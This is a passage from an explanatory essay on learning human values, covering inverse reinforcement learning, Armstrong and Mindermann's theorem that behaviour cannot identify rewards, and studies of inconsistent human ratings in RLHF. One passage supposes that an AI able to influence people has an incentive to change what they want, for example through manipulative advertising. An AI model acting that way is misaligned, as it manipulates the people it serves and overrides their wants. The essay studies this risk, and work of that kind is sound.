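where the sum covers every available action a′. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if they take action a and then act as well as possible. The number β measures how reliable they are. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. If cake has a Q-value one unit higher than fruit, someone with β = 1 picks cake 73% of the time and someone with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time.

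Economists use the same formula but explain it differently. In their models, people always take the best action, and their behaviour looks noisy only because they know things that the observer doesn't. Suppose someone who usually has cake takes fruit on Tuesday. She may have made a mistake, or she may have had an upset stomach. Both explanations give the same probabilities, so an observer can't tell from her choices which is right.

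Assuming that people are noisily rational causes more trouble when they repeat the same mistake. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, then loses sleep trying to finish and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, as people usually do. Rohin Shah told the podcast host Daniel Filan that an algorithm can attribute a systematic mistake to noise only by assuming that the person flips a coin every time and always gets tails. It is more likely to infer that the person wanted the result.

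### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Even if people made no systematic mistakes, many reward functions would fit what they do. Imagine that a person gets a bonus h(s) on entering each state s and pays it back on leaving. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, the new reward function is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s),

where E[h(s′)] is the average bonus in the next state. Over a whole lifetime, the bonuses and repayments cancel except for the bonus of the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does. The best plan therefore stays the same for any choice of h.

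Rawat and Rust point out an even simpler way to fit a person's behaviour. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it, noisy rationality with β = 1 reproduces their behaviour perfectly. This works however odd the behaviour is, because the reward function only encodes how often they take each action.

Recent work has generalised these results without removing the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states a theorem that behaviour determines rewards only up to bonuses and repayments of this kind, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general sets. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the inverse problem ill-posed, gives a formula for all the reward functions that fit a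 policy, and chooses among them by favouring those with a simple structure.

Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity does no harm if the AI acts in the same environment where it observed the person, but may do harm in a new one. The bonuses and repayments cancel only while actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities as before. An AI built to improve the world beyond what people could manage would change those probabilities. In principle, experiments can solve this. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments identifies the rewards up to a constant. But their proof assumes we already know how the person turns rewards into behaviour.

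### Temptation and the doughnut shop

An early attempt to relax that assumption replaced some of the random noise with specific errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models agents that may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the $110, then changes its mind on day 30 and takes the $100.

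The task was a gridworld, a simple map of squares, with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A Naive agent doesn't foresee its own changes of mind, so it heads for the cafe by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A Sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the cafe. The algorithm starts with a probability for each combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise, then raises the probabilities of the combinations that best predict the observed route.

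A single route often has several explanations. When Evans and colleagues asked people why an agent had walked past the nearer doughnut shop and eaten at the further one, some thought it hadn't known that the nearer one was open. Others thought it liked the further one better or had given in to temptation on the way to the cafe. The three most probable explanations in the researchers' model were the same as the people's.

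In the last experiment, the agent ate doughnuts twice and reached the cafe once, by the longer route. A model without temptation concluded that the agent preferred doughnuts. The model with temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. Evans and colleagues took this as support for their approach. But the human figure had a margin of error of seven points either way, so opinion may have been evenly split. The model's figure also depended on its starting assumptions, and rose when the researchers set a lower prior probability on high noise.

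The model also treats impatience as interference with what the agent really wants. Hausman interpreted Joe's regret in front of the mirror the same way. Someone who sided with Joe in the cafeteria could take the same routes as evidence that the agent really prefers doughnuts when they are close, and the routes would be consistent with that reading.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which errors were possible. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an AI could learn without such a list. They describe a person by two things. The reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. If π is the person's policy, then

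π = p(R).

The AI observes only π and has to work out p and R. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the AI knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in states they will never be in, so more observation can't help. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

The theorem is that for every reward function R and every policy π, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

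This planner is a strange description of a person, since what they want has no effect on what they do. But it belongs to one of several degenerate pairs of planner and reward function, which fit the behaviour perfectly without explaining it. Another pair has a greedy planner, p_g, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function, R_π, which gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. A third reverses both parts, so the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

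The same reversal works on any explanation. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

For every account of what someone wants, there is another in which they want exactly the opposite, and both predict the same behaviour in every situation.

Suppose Ruth picks cake over fruit every day. Four of the possible explanations are:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | Better lunch for Ruth |
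| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She likes cake and is rational | p_g | R_π | Cake |
| She hates cake and always does what she likes least | −p_g | −R_π | Fruit |
| She wants nothing and acts from habit | Always produces π | 0 everywhere | No difference |
| She values her health but hunger sways her | A realistic mixture of skill and bias | Higher for fruit | Fruit |

Most people would dismiss the second and third rows, and would probably want to know more about Ruth's life before deciding between the others. But each explanation can be extended to everything she does. The last one also has an opposite, in which Ruth wants to ruin her health, usually works against that wish, and acts on it only when hunger takes over. An AI that accepted this opposite explanation would help her become ill.

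The possible harm is large when measured by regret, the difference between the reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could earn. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) showing that whatever an AI does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function.

Comparing R with −R shows why. Suppose the AI's policy earns V under R, where the best policy would earn M and the worst m. Its regret under R is M − V. Under −R, it earns −V and the best policy would earn −m, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the regret of the worst policy under R, so one of them must be at least half of M − m. Applying this to the R with the largest gap between M and m gives the bound, which describes the worst case and doesn't show that the harmful reward function is likely.

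*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a related result about records of a person's life. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same records but call for different actions. A method that uses only the records must choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. The probabilities of the two right actions add up to at most one, so in at least one world the method fails at least half the time, however long the records are. The paper adds that this doesn't make personal preferences impossible to learn, but that more of the same evidence can't replace a missing kind of evidence.

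Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an AI that can influence people may have an incentive to change what they want. If it shows Ruth manipulative advertisements and she starts buying more cake, it may have overridden her wants, or she may be rationally pursuing new ones. Even if the AI gives the second explanation a very low probability, it may expect to gain by changing her, because it can choose new wants that are very easy to satisfy.

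### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations over complicated ones, doesn't help here, although it usually weakens results of this kind. They measure an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Applying p to R produces π, so a program for any compatible pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. But a program for π needs only a few more lines to become a degenerate pair, such as an instruction to return 1 if an action matches π and 0 if it doesn't. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as short as any compatible pair can be. The reversed pair (−p, −R) is only two minus signs longer than (p, R), so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's wants from their opposites either.

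The length of "a few more lines" depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the realistic account of Ruth is the single symbol 0 and every other account is enormously long. For any two languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same account differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the result to languages in which the operations that build the degenerate and reversed pairs add at most c to a program's length. They call a language reasonable if c seems intuitively small. Ordinary programming languages appear to qualify, but there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language. The result might not apply to a language with a built-in concept of human desire, but its designer would have supplied the missing information by including that concept.

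Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for reasonable languages, the degenerate pairs are among the simplest and reversing a pair barely changes its complexity. They only conjecture that the reasonable pair, which matches human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their first argument is that the reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias. A realistic planner has to include details such as those found in one experiment, where the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

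They also argue that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and even with the order of questions, so any particular pair contains extra information about whoever is judging. This supports the conjecture, but it also casts doubt on whether a single reasonable pair exists. Their last argument, that thinkers have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without success, is weaker, and they admit it isn't a proof.

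Choosing the simplest pair doesn't reliably identify the reasonable one, whether or not the conjecture is true. If it is false, the degenerate pairs are just as simple as the reasonable one, and if it is true, they are simpler, so this rule leads to a wrong answer.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem. A measure that includes running time might penalize the greedy pair, because its planner has to evaluate π once for every available action. But the pair in which Ruth acts from habit runs as fast as π. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three degenerate pairs, but would probably allow mixtures in which Ruth acts from habit in some states and greedily in others.

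### Evidence from speech and the brain

Ruth could tell the AI that she wishes she ate more fruit. But her policy covers everything she does, including what she says, so the degenerate pairs explain her words as easily as her lunches. For example, if she wants nothing and acts from habit, then talking about fruit is one of her habits. To use her words as evidence, the AI has to assume that people usually mean what they say about their own wants, which is a sensible assumption, but one about her planner. The assumption also doesn't help if her answer, like Joe's, depends on where the AI asks her.

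The theorem concerns only behaviour, so evidence about how the brain produces behaviour could help. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she must call or fold. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand those two reward functions are exact opposites. Alice calls. She may want to win and think her cards are better, or she may want to lose and expect to because Bob seems confident.

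Reading the program that Alice follows could settle this. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she is playing for money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when the chance is below one half, she is playing to lose. But this works only if the quantity labelled as her chance of winning is her estimate of it. Brain activity has no such labels, so someone would still have to decide which patterns represent a want and which represent an impulse that gets in its way.

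### Adding a few assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a value learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and that it can't get these from observation. They don't consider the problem hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must already share some of these assumptions. A few might be enough for an AI to learn the rest from data. Armstrong later proposed a procedure that uses such assumptions to construct a single utility function.

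A natural first assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This excludes the Ruth who always does what she likes least, but not the Ruth who likes cake. If anything, it favours the Ruth who likes cake over the Ruth who values her health, because the Ruth who likes cake makes no mistakes. Shared human judgements don't always settle a case either, as the nearly even split over the doughnuts shows.

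Choices can reveal more about what a person wants if we make stronger assumptions. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, considers an AI that makes choices for a person, sometimes following the person's utilities and sometimes its own. He assumes that both sets of utilities lead to noisily rational choices. With at least four options, the AI's choices almost always reveal both utility functions, but not which one belongs to the person. Observing the person's own choices as well shows which one is theirs, provided those choices really are noisily rational.

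### Learning errors from tasks with known goals

Shah and colleagues tested whether an AI could learn people's errors if it knew what they wanted in some tasks. They used simulated people in a 14-by-14 gridworld with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or impatient (either Naive or Sophisticated), and each type also had a noisy version.

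A neural network served as the planner. In the first method, the researchers trained it on 7,000 examples with known rewards to teach it how the simulated people planned, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 more. In the second, they used no known rewards. They first trained the network to plan perfectly, then adjusted it and the inferred rewards together to fit the behaviour. The score is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would earn by planning to maximise the inferred rewards.

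| Assumption | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Goals are known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| People are close to optimal | 86.4% |
| People are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| People are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| None of these | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. With none of these assumptions, the algorithm found a planner and rewards that together fitted the behaviour, but the rewards were almost useless. It still predicted behaviour better. When the researchers rearranged the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72% of the perfect planners' actions, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. Judging value learners only by their predictions can therefore favour the one that has learned least about what people want.

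Learning the planner also made the inferred rewards worse. For simulated people who planned perfectly, an exact planning program recovered rewards worth 98.1% of the maximum, but the network trained on known goals reached only 86.9%. This drop was larger than the benefit of learning the errors, but it is an engineering problem that better networks could reduce.

A more serious limitation is that both methods assume a person plans the same way in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different areas of life. Goals are easiest to know in games. Rawat and Rust mention a study that safely assumed professional tennis players wanted to win, and inferred what they believed about their serves. But the AI could learn little about how hunger affects Ruth from how a player misjudges a serve. It would need examples of lunches where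 it already knew what she wanted.

Shah later told Filan he was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour alone and then optimising it perfectly would not work. He still expected useful AI systems to infer people's preferences, but mostly by asking questions, reading, and checking their plans with the people they were helping.

### Models that are slightly wrong

An AI could instead use the best available account of human error and accept that it is slightly wrong. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt explains why this is risky in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*. A model is misspecified if none of its possible settings matches reality. Suppose someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. No slope is correct, so the fitted slope depends on which part of the curve the data come from, and collecting more data from the same part doesn't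 help.

Utility functions in these models are latent variables, which researchers infer from behaviour because they can't observe them directly. Steinhardt gives the example of a model of which drinks people buy that leaves out the weather. People want cold drinks on hot days, so the model may attribute the preference to something else that varies with temperature, or may represent people as not caring much which drink they get. Labelling a variable "the utility function" doesn't ensure that it represents what people want, and Steinhardt adds that people's preferences may not be representable by a utility function at all. If they aren't, the variable has no true value to match, and the result depends on which situations the researchers observed.

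Skalse and Abate show that even a mild error in modelling how steeply a person discounts the future, or how their actions lead to outcomes, can make the inferred rewards badly wrong. Errors about discounting are likely in practice, because most algorithms assume that people discount by the same proportion at every step, whereas the evidence suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes them better.

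Steinhardt suggests judging a latent variable by whether it leads to good predictions in many different situations, including hypothetical ones. This test would expose the straight line and the missing weather. But Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs would pass it, because they predict a person's behaviour perfectly in every situation.

### When there may be no reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the person has a reward function, and prove that it can't be identified from behaviour alone. Shah and colleagues gave each of their simulated people a reward function, so they could score the inferred rewards against it. Neither result addresses whether people with incoherent preferences have a reward function.

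A good fit to someone's behaviour doesn't show what they want, because for any behaviour there is some pair of a reward function and a planner (a rule for choosing actions given a reward function) that fits it. Suppose someone goes round a money pump, paying for a series of swaps that leaves them with the item they started with. The reward function R_π assigns a reward of 1 to each swap they make, and the greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Together, these describe the person as a perfectly rational agent who likes swapping.

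Imagine two versions of Ruth who would say and do the same things in every situation. The first has a settled view that her health matters more than cake, but hunger stops her from acting on it. The second has no settled view. Like Joe, she changes her mind between the counter and home, and neither opinion is more truly hers. With the right normative assumptions, an AI could in principle discover what the first Ruth wants. The same assumptions would lead it to infer the same reward function for the second Ruth, even though she has no overall preference to discover.

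## What human ratings of AI answers measure

Chatbot developers already use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to learn a numerical score from human judgements, though a much narrower score than ambitious value learning needs. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual form of RLHF. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, typically a neural network, that scores any possible answer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The method assumes that people's choices reflect a true reward function, apart from some noise.

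### Fitting one scale to many choices

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the noisy rationality formula from inverse reinforcement learning, with two options and β = 1, so equal rewards give each option a probability of 50%. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local approximation, which doesn't imply that human values lie on a single scale.

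Training returns a single scale even when none fits. Suppose people compare three answers equally often and prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Under the formula, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds. Odds of two to one would need a difference of about 0.69 in each pair, so

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 2.08.

The left side is zero for any rewards, so no rewards fit exactly. The best approximation gives all three answers the same reward. Each answer wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one of the other answers and a third with the remaining one, which averages to the half that equal rewards predict. The reward model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, and its predictions no longer contain the cycle. It would make the same predictions for people who couldn't tell the three answers apart.

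Pooled ratings can form a cycle even when each rater's preferences are coherent. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model trained on their pooled choices can't distinguish three coherent people from one incoherent person.

The fit can also reverse a ranking that isn't circular. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which about 60% of choices favour A over B, 60% favour A over C, and 88% favour B over C. The majority choices give the order A, B, C. But if people compare all three pairs equally often, the fit ranks answers by their average share of wins, which is 64% for B and 60% for A, so B comes first. If they compared A with B far more often than the other pairs, A would come first. The answer that the reward model scores highest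 therefore depends on how often the developers asked people to compare each pair.

Cycles in real data seem to be small. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. By Xing's measure, cycles made up 4.2% of the pattern in the votes, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The difference was statistically significant, but it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. A single scale still predicted the votes almost as well as possible. The votes came from many people and prompts, so they don't show that any one voter had circular preferences.

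Some newer training methods do not rank answers on a single scale. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two players. Each player picks an answer, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. In the cycle above, the best strategy is to give each answer a third of the time, because an opponent could beat any fixed choice two-thirds of the time. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) propose other ways to accommodate cycles. These methods keep information that a reward model discards, but they learn how to choose answers and do not produce a utility function for an AI to maximise.

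### Ratings without opinions

All these methods assume that a rating expresses a preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, ICML 2026) argues that developers should check whether it does before deciding how to combine ratings. The paper draws on survey research from the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse asked people the same political questions months apart and found that their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Researchers call an answer from someone with no real opinion a non-attitude. A constructed preference is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind, as the students pricing a mug may have done.

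Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two public datasets. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models. They rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such a scale adds noise to each person's ratings. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. These prompts were requests that someone might send to an AI, many of them borderline, rather than an AI's answers.

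Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Both shares include rating differences that may be reasonable. PRISM pairs were matched by prompt, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the rest, the ratings could reasonably differ because one answer was better. A wider search of PRISM found 54.9% of pairs inconsistent, but it also matched by prompt, and participants usually rated several different answers to each opening prompt. In PluriHarms, the 673 pairs came from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues thought that four of the seven differed in ways that should affect the rating, and roughly 100 of the 240 rating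 differences went in the direction they considered correct.

Stronger evidence comes from the 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave conflicting scores to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
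| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The percentages cover only conflicting ratings, so they don't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes. The sorting also depended on the researchers' judgement of, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the exchange. They classed all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes and take this as support for their categories, but the criterion makes this result almost inevitable.

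The other seven non-attitudes concerned factual questions, and none concerned a moral or political question or a matter of taste. The study therefore gives little reason to think people have no opinions about what matters most to them. The constructed preferences are a bigger problem for value learning. Someone could praise the reply about Kanye West as balanced or criticise it as evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different quality each time they rated it.

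Seven pairs of prompts in PluriHarms allowed a test of how wording affects ratings. A single researcher judged that the prompts in three pairs asked for the same thing, yet 16.7% of the paired ratings for those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, the researcher judged one prompt less harmful than the other, but 7.9% of the paired ratings put the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. These results depend on that researcher's judgments, and seven pairs are too few to show how common such effects are.

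### Does inconsistency change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent raters' errors don't largely cancel out across many raters, as random errors would, because inconsistent raters in PluriHarms tended to be more permissive. On average, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. The researchers also report that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

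In this part of the study, the researchers measured inconsistency differently, by comparing how much each person's scores varied among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how much a random selection of that person's scores varied. Someone who carefully separated mild requests from serious ones within a theme could therefore look inconsistent. The link with permissiveness may be real, but nobody rated the same prompt twice, so it doesn't show that permissive raters change their minds more often.

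The 18.6% also seems to combine the results of two filters. In simulated panels of five raters, removing the less consistent half of the raters reversed the majority on 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%), and removing the more consistent half reversed it on 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on filtered ratings would be better.

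### Other explanations

Tired or hurried raters could produce many of the same conflicts. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the conflicts persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the content and wording of prompts. This doesn't rule out inattention in particular cases, since someone can pass a check and still barely glance at a greeting. The person who gave 47 to a reply that only repeated the user's words probably hadn't read it.

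A statistician might prefer to keep the reward model and improve how it handles noise, for example by estimating each rater's reliability and each comparison's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but object that different failures need different remedies. Developers should discard a rating from someone with no opinion, but they should ask a better question if the wording produced the opinion.

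Xing identifies a further obstacle. Suppose the log odds of choosing one answer over another are

η + βΔ,

where Δ is how much better the answer would seem after careful thought, β is how closely the rater attends to the difference, and η is a bias, such as a liking for familiar formats. A 50–50 split could mean that two answers are equally good or that one has a serious flaw which few people notice. With suitable biases, any rewards at all fit any set of choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity thus returns in a simple rating task, and more ratings of the same kind don't remove it.

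Measuring response times as well as choices might help. In an experiment in which 25 people judged the angles of bars, they took 2.2 seconds on average when the two options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference between them was largest. Response times therefore carried information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. But the experiment had a correct answer that the researchers knew, and ratings of values usually don't.

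Another defence of ratings is that their instability is informative. Someone who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts could be said to have a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to interpret constructed preferences, as long as the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations and not from irrelevant wording. But, as with averaging the two valuations of a mug, the percentage depends on how often the researchers ask each version of the question.

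### Newer tests of consistency

A more direct test is to ask people the same question twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, choosing between answers to their own past questions to ChatGPT. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that strong preferences are more stable than weak ones.

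In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when their choice is swapped for the answer they rejected. Fifty people compared chatbot answers and explained some of their choices. Four times each, the page that asked for an explanation showed the rejected answer as if it were their choice. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the answer they had just rejected. This doesn't prove that they had no preference, because they couldn't see both answers again and some of their explanations still described the original choice. In an earlier experiment on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of such swaps, so people may be harder to fool about things they care about.

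A developer could easily miss unstable ratings. When Wu reversed a random 10% of the choices used to train a reward model, the model's accuracy on new comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

Raters can be consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, and their ratings were highly stable when they saw the same pair again after a long delay and in the opposite order. Judging similarity is a more descriptive task than judging which answer is better, so people could rate similarity consistently and still have unstable preferences. But the result is evidence against the idea that paid raters are simply careless.

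### Correcting people or overruling them

Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers should correct for the effects that make ratings unstable. Correction assumes that these effects hide a person's true values, and the researchers question whether those values correspond to anything real. They also ask whether correction might remove valuable information, or even give someone a way to discard inconvenient feedback.

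A developer can safely discard the 47 and keep the 1, because almost anyone would agree that a reply which only repeats the question deserves a low score. As with the electricity tariffs, this standard doesn't depend on the rater's preferences. There is no such standard for choosing between the two scores for the reply about Kanye West, so a developer who picked one would be deciding whether balance matters more than directness.

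Developers already make less obvious corrections. When cycles in people's choices contradict a trusted reward model, the method in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects those choices or gives them less weight. The resulting labels agreed with human judgement more closely than people's unaided labels did, even on subjective questions, where agreement was 84% instead of 76%. But the usual sources of cycles listed in the paper include disagreements between groups and questions with several defensible best answers, so some of the choices the method corrects may not be mistakes.

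*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on strong preferences because slight ones were too unstable. This gives cleaner data, but a weak preference can be genuine. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses training and question design to make raters' choices follow the developers' chosen formula. A better fit afterward may show only that the training worked.

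Removing the raters that the PluriHarms filter labelled inconsistent made the average judgement stricter. A company that wanted a stricter chatbot could therefore exclude permissive people and claim to be improving data quality. Ghafouri and colleagues don't propose this, and they suggest giving some unstable ratings less weight instead of deleting them. But that would still reduce those people's influence, by an amount somebody has to choose.

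### From chatbot answers to human values

The raters' conflicting scores can't show that people have no utility function. Rating a chatbot's answer is a far smaller task than saying how the world should go, and someone who scores a greeting at random may still have firm views about honesty or how to bring up a child. The raters were also doing brief paid work, whereas Shah's version of ambitious value learning allows unlimited questions and as much time to think as people need. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and used preferences instead.

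A successful reward model doesn't show that raters have a coherent utility function, because training produces a single scale whatever the raters are like. Asking raters more questions would average out random errors, but it wouldn't show which of the two scores for the reactor requests an AI should use.

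## Armstrong's procedure for building one utility function from many preferences

When someone's ratings or choices conflict and nothing shows which are right, an AI could still construct a utility function that takes account of them all. Stuart Armstrong, who had proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants, described a way to do this in a 2019 online post, "Research Agenda v0.9". His method combines the many small preferences in one person's mind into a single utility function, U_H (H for human). Armstrong doubts that there is a true utility function to discover, so he describes the process as synthesising U_H rather than learning it. He wants U_H to be adequate, which means respecting most of what the person cares about and leading to no disasters.

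An earlier post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, also set out to extract one consistent reward function from one person's inconsistent values. Armstrong thought conflicts between different people would be easier to resolve, and the agenda leaves them for later.

### Preferences in mental models

Armstrong's procedure builds the utility function from partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations within a person's mental model of a small part of the world. The situations differ in one respect and are otherwise the same. In *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Armstrong gives the example of someone who is going to the cinema and would like a friend to come too. Their mental model contains the film, themselves and whether the friend is there, and almost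 nothing else affects it. Wishing to be rich rather than poor is another partial preference, and so is not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of muggers. Each has a weight, which measures how strongly the person feels about it.

Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models because people sometimes lie about what they want or fail to act on it. When they lie, he says, they generally know that their words don't match what they are thinking. He acknowledges that treating these inner judgements as the person's preferences is a normative assumption. This approach gets round the theorem because mental models are facts about how a brain works, not just about what the person does. The two versions of Ruth who behaved identically in every situation could therefore have different preferences if they thought about lunch differently.

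### Short questions

At any moment, a person has only a few of these models in mind. An AI could ask about the rest, but a question can create a preference, and a long conversation can create extreme ones. Armstrong therefore relies on one-step hypotheticals, short questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind. The AI may ask someone to imagine being in space with their family, but it may not tell a long story first. U_H depends on how the person would answer millions of these questions, and the AI would have to predict most of the answers without asking.

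*Simple and composite partial preferences* discusses whether to sacrifice a human life to save a relic. Someone may answer at once that no sentimental object is worth a life, or that a relic millions have worshipped is worth ten lives. Either answer is a single comparison in a single mental model. If the person instead weighs several considerations before answering, Armstrong breaks the answer into the separate preferences involved, rather than counting it as one partial preference, and treats the reasoning that connects them as a meta-preference.

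Some preferences are conditional. In *Conditional meta-preferences*, Armstrong imagines someone who would want to keep believing in a cause despite strong evidence against it, but would want to abandon it if most of their social group did. A wish to adopt any view that a convincing argument supports is more dangerous, because it would let the AI use the long, persuasive conversations that the short questions were meant to exclude. Armstrong accepts a conditional preference only if a small amount of information could meet its condition with little risk of manipulating the person.

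Armstrong also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, however certain the person feels. *Models of preferences in distant situations* distinguishes what someone would think in such a situation, what they now expect they would think, and an expectation based on a factual mistake about it. Armstrong discards the mistaken expectation. The first two can still conflict, since people may change their minds once they are in the situation.

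He treats other factual mistakes the same way. Suppose someone wants to date a particular person because they think the relationship would make them happy and respected. The AI keeps their wishes for happiness and respect, but steers them away from the relationship if it would bring neither.

### Connecting thoughts to the world

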